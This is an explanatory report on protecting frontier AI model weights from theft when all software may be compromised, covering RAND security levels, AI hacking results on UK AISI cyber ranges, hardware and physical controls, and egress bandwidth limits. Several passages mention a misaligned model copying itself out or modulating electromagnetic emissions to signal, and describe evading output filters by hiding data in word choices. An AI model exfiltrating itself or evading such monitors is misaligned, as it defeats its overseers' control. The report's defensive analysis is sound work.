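# Protecting AI model weights when every piece of software may be broken

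## Model weights and the attacker who can break any software

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from data. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The program that does this arithmetic is fairly short, and nearly everything that took money and time to produce is in the weights. Someone who copies the weights has therefore, for most purposes, copied the model.

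Protecting weights mostly means preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of where it is stored. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report singles out the weights because stealing them costs less than building a comparable model. A rival starting from scratch needs data, research know-how and a great many chips. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who holds the weights needs only enough hardware to run them and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

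The owner also cannot supervise how a thief uses the model. A company can refuse a customer's request or close an account, but it can do neither with a copy in someone else's data centre. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on AI security, noted in a conference talk that whoever steals a model can remove the safety training its developer added before release (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The owner cannot get the copy back either. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

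### How large the weights are and where they sit

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two trillion bytes, or two terabytes. At one byte per parameter, it takes up one terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so this is an illustration, but it agrees with RAND's estimate that frontier models had reached terabytes by 2024 and would grow.

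The size of the weights helps the defender, because a terabyte takes time to move and shows up in traffic records. The algorithmic secrets behind a model, as Thiergart pointed out, can fit into a couple of lines of code. But a thief who will accept a slightly worse model can reduce this advantage by rounding the weights more coarsely before sending them, which shrinks the file.

Where the weights are held depends on what their owner is doing with them. Training produces the weights by repeatedly making predictions, measuring the errors and adjusting every weight a little. During a large run, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), and the training software regularly saves full copies to disk in case of a fault. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce answers. Each group of accelerators that serves requests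 needs a complete copy in its memory, so a company with many customers runs many copies at once, often in several buildings. In storage, the weights are one or more ordinary files, which the owner can encrypt while nobody is using them.

Model weights are easier to encrypt in storage than in use, because chips need the actual numbers to compute with. In today's designs, those numbers sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory during the work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes this as one of its starting points. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. The draft lists training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as the kinds of work that need direct access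 to weights.

RAND identified five settings where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, a company's internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations run by other organisations on their own premises. In May 2025, Thiergart added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, a habit she expected to fade.

Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A customer wants an answer to a question, and a researcher may want only test scores. RAND therefore concluded that an owner can put the weights behind a narrow interface that allows use and resists copying. But the interface has to stay available for a commercial model to answer millions of questions, so the owner can't isolate the weights completely.

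### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and, for each class, defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) as the protection that would stop it. The table condenses the definitions of the attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints them in full.

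| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Other advantages | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
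| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 |

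The budgets understate what the stronger attackers can do. States reuse the tools they build, as RAND noted, so one more operation can cost them far less than an outsider would pay to develop the same capability. The top cyber nations can also each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The levels are cumulative, and the number of independent layers of defence doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 on, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and wants the assumptions behind the system's security to rest on specialised hardware. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

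Experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Such wide disagreement among professionals is a good reason to treat the upper levels as informed proposals. No developer has publicly shown that it meets them. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed from informal contact that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, and that a few were starting on parts of SL4.

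The SL5 draft adopts the top attacker almost unchanged. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a state-backed attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of the public state of the art and work for years with up to $1 billion. Their main case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a foreign government than almost anything else it could steal. They also treat the models as possible attackers, since a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

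### What AI systems could break into by the end of 2026

These classes are defined by an attacker's people, time and money, and AI has begun to change what an attacker can do with them. Skilled labour used to be the scarce resource in a serious break-in, especially for finding zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. In May 2025 Thiergart reported as a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a single zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers.

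The best public measurements since then come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Among other things, AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can finish unaided. That length at first doubled every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but by February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at under five months, and later models improved faster still.

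AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. On 1 September OpenAI announced in the post *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its framework for grading dangerous capabilities. The rating deserves some skepticism because OpenAI graded its own product and the label promotes the model's power, though it also commits the company to tighter controls.

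Stronger evidence came in December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range. It has better defences than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

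The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows domains (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. Each model started with a network connection and no login details. Its task was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, which is enough to control that domain.

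Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

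Those figures fit poorly with RAND's table. Fifteen hours and $168 are within the time and budget of an OC1 amateur, but the work (original security research against a hardened network) looks more like that of a professional team. The comparison is loose, because AISI used the models with their safeguards switched off, and an amateur cannot ordinarily get them in that state. Still, it suggests that money and headcount are becoming poor guides to what an attacker can do, at least for one who can obtain an unrestricted model. A state could train such a model, and anyone who had stolen the weights of one could run it.

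Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work to reach. However, Help Net Security notes that better tooling, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

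For someone guarding weights, the router error is probably the least reassuring of these caveats, because an OC4 or OC5 attacker will usually find a way to get a first foothold, by bribing an employee if necessary. The absence of a security team in the test is a stronger reason for reassurance, since an attack that staff notice and stop in its first hour gains little. Zero Energy also differs from a theft of weights in two ways. The range consists of Windows office systems, while AI clusters mostly run Linux, and the test ended when the model had an administrator's password, without requiring it to move a terabyte file.

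### Full software compromise as a planning assumption

Some defenders plan for full software compromise, meaning they assume that the attacker controls all general-purpose software inside the protected boundary. This includes the operating systems, the programs that share machines among users, the cluster management and monitoring tools, and the software on administrators' own computers.

The assumption is severe because software checks depend on other software. A monitoring program gets its information about the machine from the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can supply false information. The same attacker can read encryption keys out of memory, edit the logs and approve requests in an administrator's name. Security engineers use the term "trusted base" for the hardware, code and people that must behave correctly for a control to work. For an ordinary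 password check on a server, the trusted base includes the whole operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines of code. Under full software compromise, a control is reliable only if its trusted base includes none of that code. The next section sorts the available controls by this test.

Defenders had reason to assume that any software could be broken even before AI systems could hack. OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. RAND concluded that capable attackers probably know of several unreported ones at any time. Patching removes the flaws that defenders know about but doesn't show how many are left. Cheap automated search makes this problem worse for any defender whose code an attacker has used a model to examine more thoroughly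 than the defender has.

Timing is a second argument. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and they stress that buildings and chip features take years to plan and cannot be added in a hurry. Anyone who orders these now has to guess what attackers will be able to do by the time these are ready. If the length of the tasks that a model can finish alone kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years. The trend may well break before then, but a designer who plans only for what models did in 2026 is assuming that it will break soon.

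Parts of the SL5 draft apply this reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer, and for a physical cap on outgoing data that holds "even if other security measures fail".

None of this shows that every system can already be compromised. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading Zero Energy that way in remarks reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He gave mostly familiar advice, which was to take needless services off the internet, repair flaws within hours and watch for intruders. Those measures would be pointless if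 all software were certain to be compromised. Full software compromise is a planning assumption, like the size of flood an engineer designs a dam to withstand, and people can reasonably disagree about whether preparing for it is worth the expense.

The assumption understates what the attacker in the SL5 draft can do, because it covers only software. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Many of these work independently of one another, so a company could build controls that hold even when every computer it owns is compromised and still lose its weights to a technician with physical access to the hardware.

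## Which controls still hold when the software does not

One way to test any control, from a firewall to a concrete wall, is to assume that an attacker fully controls every general-purpose computer inside the protected boundary, then ask what the attacker still cannot do and what the owner must trust for that to be true. A general-purpose computer here is any machine that runs whatever program its operators load, such as a server or a laptop.

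The test is applied to a control by listing everything it needs to do its job, then crossing out everything the attacker now runs. If the remaining parts can do the job by themselves, the control holds and those parts are its trusted base; otherwise it fails.

An attacker who controls the software on ordinary machines can read the weights out of memory, shrink the file, encrypt it and queue it for sending, but still has to get it out of the data centre. The post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* lists only two ways out: a physical object such as a hard drive, and the data centre's internet connection. The cable's maximum speed and the guards who check for drives still limit an attacker who controls the computers.

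### Controls that fail with the software

Most everyday computer security does not hold when the software is broken, because it relies on the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system can bypass file permissions, malware scanners and firewall rules on ordinary servers.

Central administration lets the failure spread. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, starts from a supercomputer design in which one management zone handles machine configuration, network set-up, user identities, auditing and monitoring. An attacker in that zone can change a rule and then delete the record of the change. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a compromise of such management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

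An attacker can also evade filters that inspect outgoing text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple kinds. A pattern filter flags suspicious text such as long runs of digits, so the attacker turns the numbers into words. A perplexity filter uses a second language model to measure how surprising the text is, so the attacker hides data only in word choices that keep the score normal. Running either filter on a trustworthy machine would stop the attacker from switching it off, but these evasions would still work.

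A control that fails the test can still be useful. Permissions and quick software fixes determine how hard it is to gain full control, and they stop many attackers well short of it.

### Physical limits

Software cannot change a cable's maximum data rate or the thickness of a wall. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest sketch of a site built on such limits, though its author disclaims any expertise in security. The proposed building has a single entrance, thick concrete walls and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Guards search and scan people on their way out, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. The outgoing cables can physically carry data only at a limited rate, so sending the full weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed.

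A data diode lets data travel only one way. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other. A diode pointing into the site lets in prompts and software but lets nothing out. This completely prevents theft over that link, but it also blocks the model's answers. A diode pointing outwards blocks an intruder's commands but does not stop weights from leaving.

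### Hardware that runs firmware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a running program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that would deny the host computer access to the memory holding the weights, under settings the host cannot override. An attacker who controls only the host would then find encrypted data.

This protection depends on firmware, the low-level code inside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues explain that an attacker who can modify it can disable the memory isolation, the attestation and the encrypted data paths together. They therefore require a chip to reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, even when a fully privileged host orders the chip to install it. The check relies on a root of trust, the component that holds the first key. Current products fall short of the draft. Memory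 isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a TEE in the computer's main processor, so the owner has to trust two chips. TEEs also have a record of flaws, and the Estonian company Cybernetica (2025) has added further attacks on SGX, Intel's TEE, in successive revisions of its catalogue.

Even flawless firmware is vulnerable to the "composition attacks" that Thiergart and colleagues describe, in which a compromised host requests a series of individually approved operations that together copy the data out. A key-storage module has a similar problem. It can keep a key from ever leaving the module, but an attacker who controls an authorised server may not need the key, because they can ask the module to decrypt the weights. The module helps against full software compromise only if it also uses attestation to check what it is decrypting for.

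### Small programs with one job

Some controls run software, but so little that people can examine all of it. The simplest example is a byte counter on the outgoing line. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter calls simplicity a core advantage of bandwidth limits, because a simple processor can enforce them, which allows stronger arguments about how the limits will behave. The discussion also includes a proposal to build a gateway from a very basic device, such as a programmable chip with no operating system.

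A counter can still miss data encoded in the timing of messages. An attacker who controls the computers that send the messages can send one slightly early for a one and slightly late for a zero. Redwood Research thinks designers can keep such leaks negligible, though perhaps only by keeping the attacker off the machines that operate the cable.

An answer checker, which performs inference verification, is a much larger program. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate server recomputes a random sample of the model's answers and flags those that the genuine model would probably not have produced. They are explicit about what the owner must trust:

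- The checking server runs its code faithfully and is not itself a way out for the weights.
- The logs contain every message, exactly as it left the building.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words, since those choices could carry a hidden message.
- No side channels exist, such as message timing.

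Accurate logging is probably the hardest requirement to meet under full software compromise. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker could log the honest answer while sending a different one. This is possible if the logging program runs on an ordinary server inside the boundary, and the checker would then approve the log without detecting the substitution. Their design also allows the checking server to be isolated by anything from software containers to an air gap. Containers rely on the operating system to keep programs apart, so the design can withstand full software compromise only if the isolation is closer to an air gap.

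### Human procedure

People can refuse a request even when every computer in the building has approved it. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and two people to be present in the rooms that house the systems. These controls rely on the people and on whatever shows them what they are approving.

The draft permits enforcement either by splitting a secret between people or by an approval workflow. A workflow that runs on ordinary servers fails when the software is broken, however many managers approve a request. An attacker who controls the screen can display one request and submit another. Splitting a secret is more secure, at least until someone reassembles it on a compromised machine.

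### The controls side by side

Thiergart and colleagues arrange their controls under headings from an existing US government catalogue, such as access control and physical protection. This report instead sorts the controls into five groups by what survives a software compromise. That grouping is original analysis, as are the table's verdicts on theft and the comparison of three egress limits after the table. Most of the facts about what each control relies on come from the sources named above. The verdicts are inferred from how the controls work, not from tests.

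| Group | Control | Trusted base | What defeats it | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Cable with a low maximum rate | Parts at both ends of the link; no other links | A second way out, compression, patience | Slows it |
| Physical limits | Data diode pointing inwards | One-way optics; no return link | A hidden return link, a smuggled drive | Prevents it over that link |
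| Physical limits | Wall with searched exits | Builders and guards | Break-in, bribery, a device hidden during construction | Slows physical removal |
| Hardware with firmware | TEE on the accelerator | Chip design, factory, firmware, approved programs | Firmware flaw, physical attack, composition attack | Prevents the host from reading the weights, while it holds |
| Hardware with firmware | Key-storage module | Its firmware and its rule for who may use a key | A compromised server that still counts as authorised | Prevents copying of the key, but not its misuse |
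| Hardware with firmware | Root of trust | First key, first code, manufacturer | Stolen signing key, tampering at the factory | Prevents nothing alone; other chip protections need it |
| Small programs | Byte counter | A small processor and its code | Flaw in the code, data hidden in timing | Slows it if the counter can cut the link; otherwise reveals it |
| Small programs | Answer checker | Checking server, logs, random choices | False logs, predictable sampling | Reveals it |
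| Human procedure | Approval by two people | Both people and the device they read | Collusion, coercion, a false display | Prevents it by the route they approve |
| Fails with the software | Permissions, malware detection, firewall rules, content filters | Operating systems and management tools | Full software compromise | None against this attacker |

### One egress limit built in three ways

Suppose a company announces an egress limit of one megabit per second on the building that holds its weights. A terabyte would take about 93 days to leave at that rate, compared with 80 seconds over a link running at 100 gigabits per second. Which of these times an attacker faces depends on how the company built the limit.

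The cheapest bandwidth limit is a firewall rule. A server at the edge of the network passes traffic up to one megabit per second and drops the rest, although the link behind it could carry far more. The limit is a number in a configuration file, so an attacker who controls the server can raise it, send the weights and then restore it. Network equipment can have the same weakness. The manual for NVIDIA's UFM Enterprise, a program for managing cluster networks, describes how users can set rate limits for physical ports in a policy file. Setting one parameter to "null", its default, turns the feature off. This isn't a flaw in the product, because NVIDIA offers the feature for managing traffic, but a company that relied on it to prevent theft would be trusting the management software.

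A stronger version puts the counter on a separate network card with its own processor and memory. An attacker who controls the server then cannot control the limit, provided the card takes no settings or updates from the server. That condition needs checking, because administrators generally want to configure such cards remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation counts network cards and their firmware among the parts that enlarge the trusted base of an AI data centre. If the card is locked against changes from the server, the limit holds unless the attacker finds a flaw in the card's code or reaches the card through the management network.

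In the strongest version, the link itself cannot go faster. The company needs a component with a fixed maximum speed, such as an optical coupler (a light source and sensor in one small package) that cannot switch more than about a million times a second. The cable rarely sets such a limit, since the same glass fibre can carry very different rates depending on the electronics at its ends. No command can make the component faster, so an attacker must replace it, find another way out or wait. Compression could shorten the wait from 93 days to about six, since Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that thieves could shrink weights by up to 16 times with little loss.

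Against this attacker, the firewall guarantees nothing, the card guarantees a limit as long as its firmware is sound, and the slow link guarantees a minimum time for theft over that link. The stronger controls are less flexible because an attacker on staff computers can raise any limit that staff can raise from their desks. When demand grows, a company with a fixed-rate link has to send someone to change the hardware.

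Thiergart and colleagues ask for "physical bandwidth limitation" and, in the next sentence, for "hardware-enforced rate limiting". A fixed-rate link satisfies both. A network card with rewritable firmware arguably satisfies the second, so a standard that used that wording could lead an auditor to certify a weaker guarantee.

### Why every control still trusts something

The slow link still depends on trusting the people who chose the part, installed it, and checked that no second cable runs behind it. Redwood Research's list of remaining dangers includes drilling through the walls, staff smuggling storage out, and a small robot, hidden during construction, that later drills its way out with the data. Thiergart and colleagues add electromagnetic emissions, which an advanced model might deliberately vary to send a signal. This is partly why they ask for shielded racks.

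Relying on chips also means trusting the factory that makes them. NIST's guidance on hardware-enabled security treats the physical platform as the first layer, which helps ensure that the controls above it can be trusted. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. The owner of a data centre has few ways of finding such a backdoor.

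These controls are therefore independent of software flaws to different degrees. A fixed-rate link executes no code, and a byte counter executes only a little. The counter can also ignore the content of the messages it counts, which leaves an attacker few ways to influence it, and its program may be small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. A TEE runs far more code and continually takes requests from a host that may be hostile. An answer checker has to run an entire language model on text that the attacker may have written, so its place in the "small programs" group is doubtful. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping its code simple, even if that makes it slower, and running several checkers under separate teams.

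Several controls protect better than one only to the extent that they fail independently. For encrypted links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware does not expose the traffic. To count outgoing data, Redwood Research proposes splitting the light in the fibre between several monitors and building some of them by a different manufacturing process, since monitors with the same chip could all share one backdoor.

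## The case for limiting how much data can leave

An attacker can send a company's emails or source code out in minutes over almost any connection, so the owner has to keep the attacker from reaching them. Model weights are much larger, so their owner can also limit the outgoing data rate so that a full copy takes months to leave. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for this in 2024, in the post that proposed the walled data centre with slow outgoing cables.

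Greenblatt compared the size of the weights with the total amount of text the model's servers send out over its lifetime. If the text isn't vastly larger than the weights, the owner can set an egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, that lets the answers through and leaves little spare capacity for a thief to send out the weights. He expected this condition to hold for a company's best model, because a company that planned to generate far more text than the model had read in training would usually do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. Also, much of the text a language model handles is input, such as documents to summarise, which the servers don't have to send out.

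He concluded that the data a leading model sends out would probably exceed the model's own size by at most a few orders of magnitude, and he called this ratio the main uncertainty in the plan. The argument is weaker for cheaper models that companies build to answer enormous numbers of requests.

The other attraction is that a byte counter is simple and gives the same total whether the sender is a foreign intelligence service, an employee or a model trying to copy itself out.

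Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a limit could fairly cheaply force attackers to breach the building's physical security, for example by carrying out a drive. He thought it about 60% likely that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. These are one person's guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought, and no security specialist had reviewed the post. Even so, a chance of about 25% of ruling out all purely remote theft is high for such a simple control.

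### How long a theft must take

Suppose the owner allows a fixed amount of data to leave each day. A thief who wants to stay hidden can't use all of it, because customers still expect their answers. The amount stolen per day is the cap multiplied by the share of it that the thief can use, which gives:

minimum theft time (in days) = weight size ÷ (daily cap × usable share)

Suppose, in round numbers, that a model has 1 terabyte (TB) of weights and its service sends out 1 TB of text a day. If the cap on outgoing data is also 1 TB a day and the thief can use all of it, the theft takes one day. The table shows how the time changes with the cap and the share of it the thief can use.

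| Daily cap | Thief uses 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years | 274 years |

A tenfold cut in either the cap or the share delays the thief by the same amount. The owner can set only the cap directly, and lowering it below normal traffic means compressing the answers or turning customers away. The thief can also compress the weights, which reduces the weight size in the formula and shortens every time in the table.

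A link fast enough for peak traffic also gives a thief spare capacity in quieter hours. Suppose traffic averages 1 TB a day but reaches twice that rate at its peak. If speed is the link's only limit, it must be able to carry 2 TB a day, so a thief who fills the quiet hours could take 1 TB in a day without delaying any answers. A daily budget removes most of this spare capacity. If a counter cuts the line after 1.1 TB, only 0.1 TB is spare on an average day, and the same theft takes ten days.

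The cap in the formula also has to cover every building that holds a copy. A company might serve the model from ten sites, each with its own 1 TB cap. A thief who controlled the computers at all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and, by using each cap in full, finish in 2.4 hours.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A cap at the level of normal traffic may already be tight enough, even though a thief could steal the weights under it in only a day. To finish that quickly, the thief would have to replace every answer with stolen data. Customers would receive no answers, and engineers would cut the link long before the day was over.

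Whether that is right depends on how fast the weights are stolen. Fast, intermediate and slow are rough, informal labels.

In a fast theft, the attacker uses all the available bandwidth and tries to finish before anyone reacts. The objection is sound here, but only because the cap exists. Without it, stealing the terabyte over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds, which is too quick for most alarms. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a monitor built to detect, from the traffic between machines, whether someone is training a model on them. It took a reading every 15 seconds on a link of the same speed, and the readings were combined into five-minute averages. That was adequate for spotting a training run that lasts for days, but an 80-second theft would be over before the first average was complete. With the cap,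 the same theft takes a day, which gives people time to act.

An intermediate theft uses perhaps a tenth to a half of the cap, so it lasts between two and ten days in the running example. Customers see slow answers and occasional errors, which look much like an ordinary fault. The attacker might start on a holiday weekend, or wait for a genuine fault to mask the theft. If all the software is compromised, the attacker can also make engineers' screens show healthy figures while customers complain. The outcome depends on how quickly staff suspect theft and get the authority to disconnect a service that earns money. A counter that the attacker cannot reach helps a great deal if staff trust it over their dashboards. It helps less if the attacker sends stolen data in place of genuine answers, which keeps the total unchanged.

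A slow theft uses 1% of the cap or less and hides the stolen data inside answers that look normal to customers. The objection fails completely in this case, because there is no outage and the total amount of data leaving never changes. In the running example, the theft would take 100 days at 1% of the cap and nearly three years at 0.1%.

Greenblatt argued that an attacker would struggle to use much more than a small fraction of the data allowed out. Sending huge numbers of fake requests for weeks would be hard to conceal, and altering the answers to real ones risks making them noticeably worse. If he is right, even a cap somewhat above the size of the weights gives useful protection. A slow theft is also worth less, because the company may have replaced the model before the copy is complete. That is some comfort if the thief is a commercial rival, but less if the danger is a particular ability,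 such as help with building weapons, which a three-year-old copy would still have.

### Enforcing the cap with cables and glass

A cap enforced by a server offers little protection if all the software is compromised, as the comparison of the firewall rule with the fixed-rate link showed. In Greenblatt's design, the data cables therefore run through the building's single entrance, so there is only one place to measure and guard.

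The optical splitters that feed Greenblatt's independent counters can be plain pieces of glass, with no software to attack. He suggests keeping the counters off the internet and attaching a display to each for staff to read. This makes the counters hard to tamper with remotely, but they only help if someone watches the displays or a separate circuit cuts the line when the count reaches the daily budget. Otherwise, only the slow cable limits the theft.

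Incoming traffic makes limiting outgoing data harder, because a data centre may receive far more than it sends. Slowing an ordinary two-way connection would also delay the prompts, software and training data coming in. Greenblatt would put some of the incoming traffic on one-way links so that the outgoing side can be slow, though he was unsure how easy this is. Common internet protocols require the receiver to acknowledge the data it gets, so those acknowledgements must leave by the slow line unless engineers write software that does without them. Remote administration also needs some outgoing capacity, and Greenblatt expects the total to be tiny.

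The strict rules need not apply until training starts. Before then, the site holds nothing worth stealing, so builders and engineers could come and go freely. He also suggests training the model at a separate site with even tighter limits and then carrying the finished weights to the inference site by hand.

Greenblatt points out that an attacker who controls the servers but cannot get the weights out could still run the model there in secret and send out only its answers. He considers this much less bad than losing the weights, since the owner can stop it by regaining control of the servers. The attacker could also use the site's chips to train a smaller imitation of the model, which would take less time to send out. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time. He also thinks it is not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere.

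### Three data centres and shuffled neurons

A single cap around everything would also restrict the company's own researchers, who may use the model more heavily than any customer. Greenblatt proposes dividing the work between three data centres:

- The inner data centre holds the weights and generates the answers. Its outgoing traffic is limited in every direction.
- The intermediate data centre stands next to it and holds the machines that approved researchers work on. It can receive answers from the inner one over a local link, but what it sends further out is limited too.
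- The outer data centre deals with customers. It passes their requests inwards and returns the answers, and never holds the weights.

Much research output never needs to leave the local network, so it uses none of the scarce outbound capacity. Neither does text that nobody outside reads. If the model drafts ten answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave, and the reasoning it writes before answering can usually stay inside too. An attacker who breaks into the outer data centre, the most exposed of the three, finds no weights there and still faces the cap on data leaving the inner one.

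Greenblatt also suggests shuffling the neurons within a layer to hinder thieves who take the weights piece by piece. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a result. The next layer multiplies each neuron's result by further weights and adds them together. Since the order of an addition doesn't affect the sum, the owner can shuffle the neurons as long as the weights leading into and out of each neuron move with it. In symbols, if a layer computes B·f(A·x), the owner reorders the rows of A and the columns of B in the same way. This changes the order of the weights in the file without changing the model's answers.

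A thief who copied part of A on Monday and part of B on Tuesday has pieces that don't fit together. If the owner shuffles the neurons every day and the theft takes 100 days, the thief ends up with 100 pieces in 100 different orders. According to Greenblatt, the thief can get around this either by sorting the neurons into a standard order after every shuffle, which is hard to do unnoticed, or by using considerably more upload capacity.

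Shuffling is a weaker defence when all the software is compromised. An attacker who controls the servers could save one complete copy on a disk inside the building and send it out gradually, and later shuffles would not change that copy. To stop this, the owner would have to keep the unencrypted weights off the servers or detect an unexplained terabyte in storage.

### What Anthropic has deployed

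The best-documented use of the idea is at Anthropic, which announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold its weights, under ASL-3, the security standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4. The company's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

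The announcement therefore partly described a goal, and Anthropic published no figure for the limit. Whatever the figure, Anthropic reported that working on the limit had made its engineers better at detecting and responding to attacks, because they first had to find out where data was leaving and why. In the fuller report on ASL-3, Anthropic called the limit a "more unique, experimental control" and a step towards isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

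By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the limits in a risk report as "network-level restrictions" that make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. That phrase fits a configurable rule in network equipment at least as well as a physical limit, such as a cable that cannot go faster, and Anthropic mentions no physical cap in the report. The company has good reason to keep such details private, but its public description alone is not enough to conclude that the limits would survive full software compromise.

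Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, and Anthropic acknowledged that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed model weight security among the "blocking interventions" in its assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

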